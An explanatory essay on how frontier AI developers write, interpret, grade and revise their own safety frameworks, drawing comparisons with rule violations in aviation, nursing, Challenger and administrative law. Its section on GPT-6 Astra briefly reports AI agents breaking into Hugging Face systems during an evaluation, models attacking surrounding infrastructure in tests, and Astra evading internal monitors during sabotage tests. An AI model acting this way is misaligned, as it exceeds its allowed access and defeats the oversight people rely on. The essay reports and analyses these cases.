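# When AI developers write, interpret, grade and revise their own safety rules

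## What a developer safety framework is and who controls it

A safety framework is a document in which a company that builds advanced AI models sets out how it will look for severe dangers in those models and what protections it will add when it finds them. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models of their time, began publishing these documents in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued its first in September of that year. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the frameworks of twelve developers, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

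Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish one and follow it, but the developer still writes it. The developer usually also interprets the framework, judges its own compliance, and can revise it. Whether a rule can restrain the company that controls it depends a good deal on what the rule contains and on who inside the company holds each of these powers.

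### What a framework contains

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful example because its parts are easy to tell apart. It begins with the three categories of risk that OpenAI tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning models that speed up the research that produces their successors. To get on the list, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The list matters because the framework sets no threshold for a danger that isn't on it. In the 2025 version, OpenAI removed persuasion because it judged that persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm, and left it to other company policies.

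Each category has capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the framework calls for stronger protections. OpenAI uses two, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches High when it can give a novice with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical when, for instance, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. At High, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release. At Critical, it also needs them during development, because such a model could do damage before it is released.

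Evaluations are tests of what a model can do. OpenAI runs automated tests with indicative scores set in advance, and if the results leave doubt, it conducts "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. Testers are supposed to use the best tools available and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. No score alone determines OpenAI's conclusion, which it reaches by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

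OpenAI staff compile the test results into a Capabilities Report and the planned protections into a Safeguards Report. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, which recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, has the same elements but is less prescriptive. For future models, Anthropic no longer lists the exact controls that each threshold requires, because it found such lists "overly rigid". It instead wants developers to make a strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely, though it does not commit to meeting that standard unilaterally. The policy presents Anthropic's own plan alongside more demanding recommendations for the whole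 industry, which the company does not promise to follow while competitors do not. The policy's main product is the Risk Report, an assessment of the catastrophic risks of Anthropic's models that the company publishes every three to six months.

### One model from test to release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through the whole process in about four weeks in the summer of 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.

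Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test built on 41 known flaws in a widely used JavaScript engine. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that in one task the model failed to exploit the intended flaw and instead used a different one it recalled from its training. So OpenAI assembled 20 flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge ended. In this second test, Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that the engine's maintainers did not yet know about. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser, where it built an attack that ran commands on the host computer once the browser opened a file. An outside firm, Irregular, also tested it. By September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

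OpenAI next worked on protections against malicious users and against the model acting on its own. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests designed to get round its training, compared with 59% for Sol. To test for the second danger, OpenAI drew on an incident in July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The tests tempted a model to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its task. Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked it in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI also added monitoring and restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and released the model on September 3. That day, in its *Safety overview* (2026), it acknowledged that Astra can sometimes evade the internal monitors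 when testers ask it to carry out sabotage.

OpenAI's pause in training is harder to match to the framework's text, which says OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes narrower measures: a two-week pause in one kind of training on OpenAI's latest models, a longer hold on the largest run, and smaller-scale work in the meantime. The large run restarted on August 28. The new controls may have been the specified standard, or the clause may not yet have applied, since in early August OpenAI had only failed to rule the threshold out. A stricter reader might have expected a full stop and a written standard first. OpenAI's posts on Astra quote the threshold but don't mention the halt clause, so they don't show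 which reading the company took.

### Four powers and who holds them

Astra's passage involved four distinct powers. The first is writing the rule, which includes choosing its categories and setting its thresholds. The second is interpreting the rule, which means deciding how words like "meaningful" and "sufficiently" apply to a particular model. The third is grading compliance, which means judging whether the company did what its rule required. The fourth is revising the text.

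The relevant people and bodies at Anthropic are the chief executive, the Board of Directors, the Responsible Scaling Officer (an employee who implements the policy) and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. In addition to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which shows how the company meets SB 53 and European rules.

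Outside accounts of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, are less detailed. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' published terms, reports in its entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* that an internal governance body must approve a safety case (a documented argument that a model is safe enough) before broad deployment. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* is positive about the update overall but calls its new governance section "thin".

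| Power | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose the text; the Board approves it in consultation with the Trust (Anthropic) | The company; its Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind the thresholds (OpenAI) | The company |
| Interpreting | The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls; the officer and the chief executive decide whether a risk assessment is adequate | The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model and whether the model has crossed a threshold; leadership accepts or rejects its advice | An internal body reviews the safety case (ConductAtlas) |
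| Grading compliance | Internal reviews and staff reports; about once a year, a third party that Anthropic commissions checks procedure | Legal and compliance reviews inside the company (OpenAI) | Internal judgment, with limited outside accountability (*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*) |
| Revising | Same route as writing | Governance Framework: senior officers propose, the legal function runs the process, two boards oversee material updates. Preparedness Framework: the Safety Advisory Group can recommend updates | The company, with three revisions since May 2024 |

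One Anthropic employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, proposes changes to the safety policy, interprets it, approves decisions to develop or deploy models, and receives reports that colleagues have broken it. The officer and the chief executive together make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the plans that follow from it. The Board and the Trust learn of the decision promptly afterwards and receive the Risk Report and the internal criticism of it. Anthropic needs their explicit approval only when its case rests largely on marginal risk, the argument that its models add relatively little to the dangers that other companies' models already create.

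So in ordinary cases the policy gives neither body a veto, although a board can overrule or dismiss a chief executive by other means. The Trust has had new powers since April. It can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's public log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026).

Staff who think the company has broken its policy can report it, anonymously if they wish. They can choose who receives the report, and the options include the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a Board member must be among the recipients. Anthropic promises to investigate, document its findings and protect the person who reported from retaliation. The Board receives a quarterly account of all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that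 involves a material safety risk. Anthropic does not have to disclose such a breach publicly. It also shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, so more people could notice a discrepancy.

OpenAI divides the work among more offices. The Safety Advisory Group has the expertise and does most of the interpreting, but its role on safeguards is only advisory. *Path to Astra* gives the company's verdict on the model without mentioning the group or the board, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether leadership followed the group's advice. The legal function determines which updates the Governance Framework needs. Material changes then go "for oversight", which is less than approval, to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for compliance in Europe.

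The two OpenAI documents also define severe harm differently. When OpenAI (2026) announced the newer Governance Framework, it described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach. Yet the Governance Framework counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses as severe, while the Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of casualties. The Governance Framework also differs in including harmful manipulation among its risks. Legislators and regulators had a say in the Governance Framework, so these differences give some idea of how much it can matter that a company is free to define its own terms.

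### Compliance and adequacy

A compliance review checks whether a developer did what its framework requires. It is separate from an adequacy review, which checks whether following the framework would keep the risk acceptably low, so a developer can pass either one and fail the other.

Anthropic's own plan for misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) in high-stakes settings is to describe the systems' abilities, its monitoring and the level of risk in its Risk Reports. The company could follow this plan by publishing every report on time and with full candour, even if the danger of sabotage rose to a level that most people would find intolerable. It would also have to explain why the benefits justified the risk, but even an unpersuasive explanation would meet that requirement. Anthropic expects to meet the stronger standard it recommends to the industry, but does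 not guarantee that it will.

In the opposite case, the rule is strong enough but the developer breaks it. A developer with OpenAI's halt clause would do this if it found that one of its models could help an expert create a new pathogen, had no safeguards fit for such a model, and kept training for another month because a rival was about to launch.

Some breaches matter much more than others. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the deadline in its policy. This broke the policy, but Anthropic judged that it had posed minimal risk. A reviewer would learn little about safety from a count of breaches that ignored their seriousness, but would still need to record the harmless ones to notice a habit of missing deadlines.

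Anthropic says its yearly third-party check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge adequacy themselves unless outsiders review a Risk Report, which the policy guarantees only in limited circumstances. OpenAI conducts its own yearly assessment of whether its Governance Framework is adequate. For European purposes, the assessment also provides for a remediation plan if the company finds that it has not adhered to its commitments. A company can be frank about its own rules in such exercises. In August, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". That statement concerns the framework's adequacy, not whether OpenAI had complied with it.

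### Why a company is not one mind

Phrases like "OpenAI judged" or "Anthropic decided" are hard to avoid on this subject, but they hide the fact that a company consists of people with different jobs and different stakes in the decision. Anthropic acknowledges this when explaining why it publishes safety goals. It says the work needs cooperation, and sometimes sacrifices, from different teams, and can clash with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Its recommendations for the most capable systems include controls strong enough to stop even a chief executive from getting round the company's usage rules. Such controls make sense only if people inside a company need protection from one another's decisions.

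The best reason to think that a self-written rule can constrain a company is that some people inside it can hold others to the rule. A researcher who wants to delay a launch can point to a text that colleagues in the product team, or their superiors, approved before anyone knew which model it would delay.

The arrangement lasts only as long as the company keeps the posts filled and influential. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The team's standing affects the rules themselves because the Head of Preparedness is one of the officers who may propose changes to the Governance Framework.

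Even when a company divides the powers among different people, those people share an interest in its success. The members of the Safety Advisory Group are OpenAI leaders, the lawyers who run the update process work for OpenAI, and the Responsible Scaling Officer is on Anthropic's staff. They may disagree sharply about a launch, but they all stand to lose if their company falls behind. Anthropic recognises this problem in its rules for outside reviews of its Risk Reports, which bar reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. Hardly any of the people who exercise the four powers day to day could meet that standard. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust come closest, but they ordinarily learn of a decision after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made it.

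## Why frontline workers break rules written by others, and how developers differ

Most research on why people break safety rules concerns frontline operators, who carry out procedures that others wrote. Psychologists and engineers who have studied pilots, nurses, railway workers and oil crews can explain fairly well how a conscientious person ends up ignoring a rule. Some of that explanation also applies when an AI company departs from its own safety framework. But an operator's best excuse is that the rule was bad and he had no way to change it, and a company that wrote its own rule can seldom say that.

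### How a shortcut becomes normal

*Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, by the psychologist James Reason (2008), treats violations as deliberate departures from safety rules by people who usually intend no harm. Reason sorts them by what prompts them. Routine violations are habitual shortcuts, like walking across the grass in a park because the architect's path is longer. Optimising violations serve a private aim, often excitement. For example, a ship's officer who is bored on a quiet voyage may pass close to another vessel to show off his handling. Workers commit situational violations when they cannot both do the job and obey the rule. Exceptional violations happen in circumstances that nobody has prepared the workers for, as at Chernobyl in 1986, where the operators shut down one safety system after another to try to finish a test.

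Reason's best example of a situational violation comes from British Rail. Its rule book forbade shunters, the workers who coupled wagons together, to stand between wagons while an engine was pushing one set towards another. They had to wait until the wagons had stopped. But sometimes the shackle was too short to reach unless the buffers were compressed, which happened only for a moment as the wagons touched. A shunter could join those wagons on the spot only by standing between them as they met. In British Rail's last years, shunters died between the buffers every year.

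Rule writers can create this kind of trap with good intentions. After an accident they usually forbid some action that contributed to it, so the range of permitted actions shrinks as a technology ages, but the range of actions needed to finish the work on time may not. A shunter who first broke the rule because he had to would soon notice that breaking it was also quicker, and Reason thinks many necessary violations become habits this way. The worker benefits at once, while an accident is unlikely and a reprimand often is too.

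Workers then pass their habits on to each other. Reason cites a survey of about 4,000 people at a petrochemical plant in north-west England, where 56% of operators and 51% of managers used "black books", or private notes on how to do a job. Work groups guard these notes and hand them on to newcomers. One reason workers gave for ignoring the official procedures was that they would never get the job done if they followed them to the letter.

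The drift also tends to go in one direction. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explains this by picturing work as movement inside a space with three edges. The firm fails financially past one edge, staff have more work than they can bear past another, and an accident happens past the third. Managers push staff away from the financial edge and staff move away from overwork, so both movements carry them towards an accident. Safety campaigns push them back, but only while the campaigns continue.

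Multiple layers of protection make the drift harder to see. A plant worker who disables one layer notices no change because the others still hold, and he can't know that someone in another department has been weakening those. Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. People in charge of cargo, passengers, schedules and crews had each been economising in their own area. Reason adds that the ship had two officers to supervise three widely separated jobs, and that managers had refused to pay for a warning light that would have told the captain about the doors. The people whose decisions drifted towards this accident mostly worked in offices, which is one reason to take Rasmussen's model seriously for AI executives, who also work under heavy competitive pressure.

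### What observers counted

Violations are hard to count because people hide them, so for *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Berman sat in the cockpit on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines and noted every departure from written procedure he could see, however trivial. He recorded 899, or about 15 per flight: 194 in the use of checklists, 391 in monitoring the aircraft and each other, and 314 in the basic procedures for flying. The crews caught or discussed only 18% of them. On the 31 flights examined for consequences, 89% of the deviations had no discernible result, but 9% put the aircraft into a state it should not have been in, such as the wrong speed or an unstable approach.

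Berman's figures include deviations of every kind. Most of those in the basic procedures looked like honest mistakes, and some others were probably sensible. A flight also involves so many small steps that the crews probably got well under 1% of them wrong. Late flights had no more deviations than punctual ones, which counts against the view that time pressure explains most rule-breaking. The study is better evidence that people learn little from taking a shortcut. On 140 occasions a pilot was late with, or left out, the call that the aircraft had a thousand feet to go before levelling off, and the autopilot levelled it off anyway.

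People can also obey a rule in a way that defeats its purpose. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine to 1,523 children in hospital. Policy required a second nurse to check the dose. They nearly always did, but rarely worked it out independently. The second nurse usually knew what answer her colleague expected, and such checks prevented no more errors than a single nurse did alone. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average. Counting signatures alone would have made the rule look much more successful than it was.

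### Rules as limits and rules as guides

Researchers disagree about whether this deviation is a problem. In *Working to rule, or working safely?*, Hale and Borys (2013) find two views in the research since 1986. In the first view, experts work out the safe way to do a job in advance, rules limit what error-prone workers may do, and managers should stamp out violations. In the second, workers are experts too, and much of their skill lies in adapting rules to situations the rule-writers never encountered. Hale and Borys try to learn from both, and put monitoring and changing rules at the centre of safety management.

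The 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform supports the second view. The emergency procedure was to gather in the accommodation block, and most of those who did so died. Some divers disobeyed, climbed down towards the sea and reached a rescue boat.

AI developers tend to treat their frameworks as guides, as OpenAI does with its "holistic judgment" and Anthropic with its looser controls. They have a case, since few people know more about frontier models than the staff who build them. But the case for letting frontline workers adapt rules depends on their seeing situations that whoever wrote the rules could not, and it doesn't carry over to developers, who write their own frameworks.

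A safety framework also differs from a shunting procedure in its purpose. The procedure is meant to keep workers from being crushed, while the framework is supposed to hold a company to a decision it made before it knew what it would have to give up. If the company's experts adapt the rule just when it becomes burdensome, they may well make a better technical judgment than the people who wrote it, but the company loses the protection it wanted from the rule.

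### Operator and developer compared

| Question | Frontline operator | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rule? | A head office, manufacturer or regulator | The developer |
| Who knows the reasons for it? | Its authors; the operator may know only the instruction | The developer, though perhaps not the people who decide on a launch |
| Who gains from a deviation? | The operator saves time or effort; the employer may gain output | The developer launches earlier or spends less |
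| Who bears the harm? | Often the operator, with colleagues, passengers or patients | Mostly the public |
| Who can detect a deviation? | Colleagues, supervisors and inspectors | Mainly the developer's own staff |
| Who can lawfully amend the rule? | Someone above the operator | The developer |

A developer that writes its own rules should break them less often. Many of the clumsy procedures in Reason's examples were written by people who did not have to use them, whereas a developer that knows its own work should be able to write rules it can follow. It also cannot plead ignorance, because it chose its own thresholds and knows, or at least once knew, what each was for. The Chernobyl operators, according to Reason, apparently did not understand the basic physics that made their actions so dangerous. But a developer that remembers why a margin is generous can also more easily argue that a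 particular model can safely use up some of it.

Frontline workers and developers also differ in what they gain by breaking a rule and who gets hurt. Shunters who misjudged the moment died, and pilots are on board the aircraft they fly. Exposure to the danger doesn't guarantee care (the young men Reason describes feel "fireproof"), and many workers aren't exposed to it, as when a nurse's mistake harms the patient. But a nurse who skips a check gains a few minutes, while a developer that skips a safeguard may gain a month's lead over its rivals. Nearly all the victims of a catastrophe would be strangers to the company. The company would face lawsuits and lose customers, but it can't lose more than it owns, whereas the public's losses could exceed that.

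Every airline pilot flies beside another pilot, yet the crews Berman watched still missed or ignored most deviations. Outsiders see much less of what an AI developer does. For example, OpenAI's posts on GPT-6 Astra never mentioned the halt clause. A developer's violations are therefore harder to excuse than an operator's, and harder for outsiders to find.

### The excuse that the rule was unworkable

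Operators often say that a rule was impossible to follow, and they are often right. Reason reports that investigators in the nuclear industry could trace nearly 70% of human performance problems to bad procedures, including ones that were out of date, incomprehensible or missing. But *Bending the rules* (2016), which draws on a study in the North Sea, warns that people's opinions of a procedure are a poor guide to its quality. It connects routine violations with poor procedures, situational violations with procedures that cover a special case badly, and exceptional violations with situations that no procedure covers.

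Even when the complaint is true, it excuses someone only if they could not have changed the rule. The shunter could neither couple those wagons legally nor rewrite the rule book. Some of the paediatric nurses in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* were in a similar position. One told an interviewer that staff had asked the children's service to drop the requirement for two nurses to check oral medicines, but the service refused. Two nurses went on signing for each dose, though the second check became largely a formality.

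A developer that finds its rule unworkable has better options. It can draft a new version, get whatever approval its process requires, publish the change with its reasons, and only then do what the old version forbade. It can also postpone the launch, because it chose the date. A company might object, with some justification, that its rivals dictated the date, but it knew about them when it wrote the rule and could have included an exception for competition. Anthropic's current policy comes close to having one.

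The better reply is that a developer may not discover the problem until the rule first applies. Reason makes the same point about ordinary procedures, whose writers can prepare people only for situations they know of or can foresee. Developers have to write safety rules for models that do not exist yet. OpenAI's framework was almost three years old before Astra required the company to apply the strictest rules to a finished model. A company in that position might find that its chosen test no longer measures anything, or that the safeguard it promised cannot be built, and it would not have been careless to miss this earlier.

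The reply explains why the rule has to change, but it does much less to justify acting before changing it. A shunter has seconds to act, but a developer normally finds the problem while the model is still on its own computers, where it can stay for a few more weeks.

A few cases are harder. Suppose a framework requires a full round of tests before any change to a released model, and the company discovers that attackers are already exploiting one of the model's flaws. Fixing the flaw at once would break the rule but would clearly be right, much as the divers were right on Piper Alpha. The company could admit the breach the next day and amend the rule that week. In a milder case, a team may realise only near a deadline that its evaluations will be late. These cases do little to excuse a developer that broke a rule in order to launch.

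If a company amends its rule or grants itself an exception whenever compliance becomes burdensome, it will have a perfect compliance record, but the rule will hardly restrain it. Something similar happened at NASA in 1985.

### The Challenger launch constraint

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, with seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings, stiff from the cold, had failed to seal a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters, and hot gas had leaked through. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, found that managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center had formally restricted launches six months before the accident because of O-ring damage, but had then continued launching.

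The restriction was a "launch constraint", a term that a 1980 Marshall memo applied to any unsolved problem in the most serious categories. The constraint was to stay in force until engineers had dealt with the cause or had sufficient reason to conclude that the problem would not occur on the next flight. On June 25, 1985, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight. The joint had two O-rings, a primary and a backup. The primary had never sealed, and hot gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, when the engineers' model allowed for at most 0.090. The gas had begun to erode the backup too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, imposed a launch constraint in July and then waived it for six flights in a row.

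Mulloy did not think he was ignoring it. He told the Commission that a constraint obliged him to "address" the problem at the review before each flight, by presenting data to show that the latest damage was within past experience and that the earlier analysis still held. He accepted an "acknowledged chance" of more damage on each flight, although the memo had required a reason to believe there would be none. Brian Russell, an engineer at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, understood a constraint to mean that nobody could launch until everyone agreed the problem was under control. He also said he hadn't realised there was a formal constraint on this joint.

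The technical case for flying was weak as well. Mulloy's team decided that the April failure had escaped notice because the leak check on the joint used too little pressure, so it used a stronger check from then on. But high pressure blew holes in the putty that shielded the O-rings, and hot gas could get through them. The nozzle O-rings had suffered damage or leakage on 12% of flights at the lowest test pressure and 88% at the highest. Witnesses from NASA and Thiokol said they had known the stronger check could make erosion worse. They accepted this because they wanted to be sure the joint had passed its test.

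Mulloy's superiors didn't know about the waivers, so they had no chance to object. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, but the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither the manager of the shuttle programme nor the official in overall charge of the launch had heard of the constraint or the six waivers. John Young, the chief astronaut, called the O-ring "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about". Mulloy told the commission that the staff who tracked open problems had mistakenly marked the O-ring problem as closed after Thiokol proposed closing it, which removed the reminder before *Challenger*'s last flight.

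The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger launch decision because she expected to find misconduct. Her *Theorizing disaster* recounts how she arrived at a revisionist account instead, published in 1996 as *The Challenger Launch Decision*. In an explanation quoted in the aviation consultancy Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she says she closely studied the three most controversial rule violations and found that they were "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules". Members of the Commission had taken "waiving" a requirement to mean brushing it aside, but at NASA a waiver was a formal procedure backed by engineering analysis.

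Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which an organisation comes to accept departures from its own standards as ordinary. In her account, NASA repeated the same steps for years: engineers found a sign of danger, managers officially acknowledged it, the engineers studied it, the managers officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each safe return made the next acceptance easier. The boosters' designers had never intended hot gas to reach the O-rings, but by 1985 managers were comparing new damage with the damage they had already accepted. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the engineers' repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back.

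Vaughan is persuasive about the waivers. Mulloy had the authority to grant them, and someone had written on Marshall's record of the problem that the project manager could lift the constraint. Her defence is less convincing on the failure to tell senior managers, which broke a written requirement, and Mulloy's "acknowledged chance" is hard to reconcile with the 1980 memo. But for anyone thinking about self-written rules, the case is more disturbing if she is right, because Marshall would then have followed the procedure six times in a row without the formal bar on launching ever delaying a launch.

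Mulloy's position was somewhere between the operator's and the developer's. He imposed the constraint, decided what it required, judged whether he had met it, and could set it aside, while the crew bore the physical risk. An AI company has the same powers over its framework. But Mulloy did not write the 1980 definition, had superiors who could have overruled him, and worked to a launch schedule he did not control.

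Mulloy's waivers also differed from an open amendment in that each covered only one flight, a difference that matters for developers. He never had to propose a general rule that the shuttle could fly with a primary seal that might fail so long as the backup was likely to hold. If he had, and the astronauts and senior managers had been able to read it, somebody would surely have objected. Sally Ride, an astronaut who sat on the Commission, raised a further problem when she questioned Mulloy. She suggested that if the team's model had failed for the nozzle joint, the team should have doubted its model for the field joints, which connected the booster's segments. Marshall had placed no constraint on the field joints, and it was one of these that leaked on *Challenger*.

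### Staff who work under their executives' rules

The frontline model still fits many people at an AI company. The engineer who runs an evaluation did not write the framework, cannot amend it and did not choose the launch date. The research above concerns pilots, nurses and industrial workers, so applying it to AI staff is a modest inference.

Suppose a framework requires testers to try seriously to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. This takes three weeks, but the executives allow ten days, so the testers drop the slowest experiments. The company releases the model and no disaster follows. By the third launch, new testers learn the ten-day version, and no one remembers deciding to shorten the testing. A second reviewer who reads the first reviewer's conclusion before signing the report is in much the same position as the second nurse.

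Colleagues don't reliably stop this, especially when the person cutting the corner is senior. Dismukes and Berman found that, when monitoring, captains caught 27.9% of the other pilot's deviations, while first officers, who are junior to them, caught 12.1%. They suspected that some first officers kept quiet to avoid tension in the cockpit. A junior researcher who thinks a vice-president has misread the safety framework has a similar reason to keep quiet, and formal complaint channels, such as Anthropic's, only partly remove that reason.

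Threats are unlikely to help much either. Reason describes a study of rule-breaking among 182 operators on a North Sea platform. Four factors together accounted for 64% of the variation: whether workers expected to break rules, whether they saw a better way to do the job, how skilled they felt, and how well managers had planned the work. Supervision and punishment accounted for 20% on their own, and adding them raised the total only to 67%. The result comes from a single platform, and 64% is remarkably high for a prediction of human behaviour. Even so, it suggests that executives who want their staff to follow the framework should first make sure the schedule leaves time to follow it.

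Rasmussen also observes that after an accident it is always easy to find someone who broke a formal rule by doing what everyone else did. An AI company could similarly explain a skipped test as one employee's lapse. Reason argues for looking beyond the individual to the conditions in which they worked. At an AI company, the executives who set those conditions are often the same people who approved the rule and could have changed it.

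## Writing and interpreting rules for one's own conduct

Lawrence Mulloy, the NASA manager who waived the O-ring constraint six times, could be generous in interpreting the definition he had to work with, but somebody else had written it. An AI developer writes its own safety framework and later decides what the words mean. If it promises "appropriate" safeguards, it gives up nothing at publication and can decide what is appropriate once it has a model to launch. Naming a test and a passing score is more restrictive, because the developer may later have to hold back a finished model or amend the text in public.

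So a drafter who will also interpret the text has a reason to leave it vague. It is harder to show whether drafters act on that reason. The closest evidence comes from American administrative law, because government agencies have long interpreted regulations they wrote themselves.

### Agencies that interpret their own regulations

Congress leaves many details of the law to agencies, which usually publish a draft regulation, invite comments and then issue a binding version. When a regulation is unclear, the agency explains what it means. Starting in 1945, the Supreme Court told judges to accept the agency's explanation unless it was "plainly erroneous or inconsistent with the regulation". Lawyers call this Auer deference, after *Auer v. Robbins*, a 1997 case in which the Court applied it.

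John Manning, a law professor, made the classic objection in *Constitutional Structure and Judicial Deference to Agency Interpretations of Agency Rules* (1996). He argued that when Congress writes a vague statute, an agency or a court decides what it means, so legislators lose control of the outcome and have a reason to be clear. But an agency that writes a vague regulation keeps control, because judges will defer to its later interpretation. It also avoids some of the objections that a precise draft would provoke, and it can change its interpretation without inviting comments on a new text. The people who must obey the regulation get less warning of what it requires. Manning wanted judges to interpret regulations for themselves and give the agency's view only as much weight as its reasons deserved.

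In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court kept Auer deference but limited it. A judge must first try every ordinary method of interpretation, and may defer only if the regulation is still genuinely ambiguous. The agency's reading must be reasonable, represent its official position and draw on its expertise. It must also reflect the agency's "fair and considered judgment", so a court may not defer to an argument the agency invented afterwards to defend itself, or to a new reading that takes people by surprise.

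Justice Elena Kagan, in a part of her opinion that three other justices joined, doubted that agencies were writing vague rules on purpose. She reasoned that regulators want people to comply, and that people comply more readily with rules they can understand.

Walters (2019), in *The Self-Delegation False Alarm*, measured the vagueness of federal regulations from 1982 to 2016. If Manning was right, agencies should have written less clearly as Auer became better known. Walters found no measurable increase in vagueness, and by one measure the regulations became more specific. He argues that the theory is wrong about how agencies behave, because they face institutional pressure to write clearly and their officials do not plan as far ahead as the theory requires.

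The study is a reason not to assume that every vague phrase is deliberate. It can't settle the question even for agencies, because courts had been deferring to them since 1945 and Walters had no clean period before that deference to use as a comparison. A measure of average vagueness could also miss one strategically chosen word in a long regulation.

It is even weaker evidence about AI developers, who lack most of the pressures that push agencies to write clearly. An agency has to answer comments from the industries it regulates, and it needs thousands of strangers to understand its rule. A developer writes mainly for its own staff, who can ask a colleague what a clause means. Vague rules give an agency only more discretion over other people, but they may let a developer launch earlier. Even if nobody at the company made a rule ambiguous on purpose, the company still decides what it means.

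### Reading honestly in one's own favour

A company can resolve an ambiguity in its own favour without anyone lying. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the same file from a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. One person in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other played the driver. After reading the file, each privately predicted what a judge would award, with a small bonus for an accurate guess. They then tried to negotiate a settlement. Delay cost both of them money, and if they failed to agree, the judge's award applied.

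The researchers varied only whether people learned which side they were on before or after reading the file. In pairs who learned before, the motorcyclist's prediction exceeded the driver's by about $18,500 on average, and 28% failed to settle. In pairs who learned after, the gap was about $6,900 and only 6% failed to settle.

Everyone had a financial reason to predict accurately, so bluffing is a poor explanation for the gap. More likely, people who already knew their side gave more weight to the evidence that helped them, and could not correct for this when asked for a neutral estimate. The bias also appears among professionals. For *Choosing the Wrong Pond* (1996), Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein asked teachers' union leaders and school board presidents in Pennsylvania which other districts were comparable to theirs, a question that matters in pay negotiations. The union leaders tended to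 name districts with higher salaries.

When a developer has to interpret a clause in its framework, everyone involved knows where their interests lie and which model the clause might delay. They knew less about this when they wrote the clause. An interpretation that the company writes down before it has a model near the threshold is therefore worth more than one it produces in launch week, even if the same people are responsible for both.

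An AI company is also in a worse position than the negotiators in the experiment. Each biased negotiator faced an opponent with the opposite bias, so the pair at least noticed that they disagreed. A developer can interpret its own rules without an opponent's consent, and if its staff share a bias, their biased interpretation will look to them like consensus.

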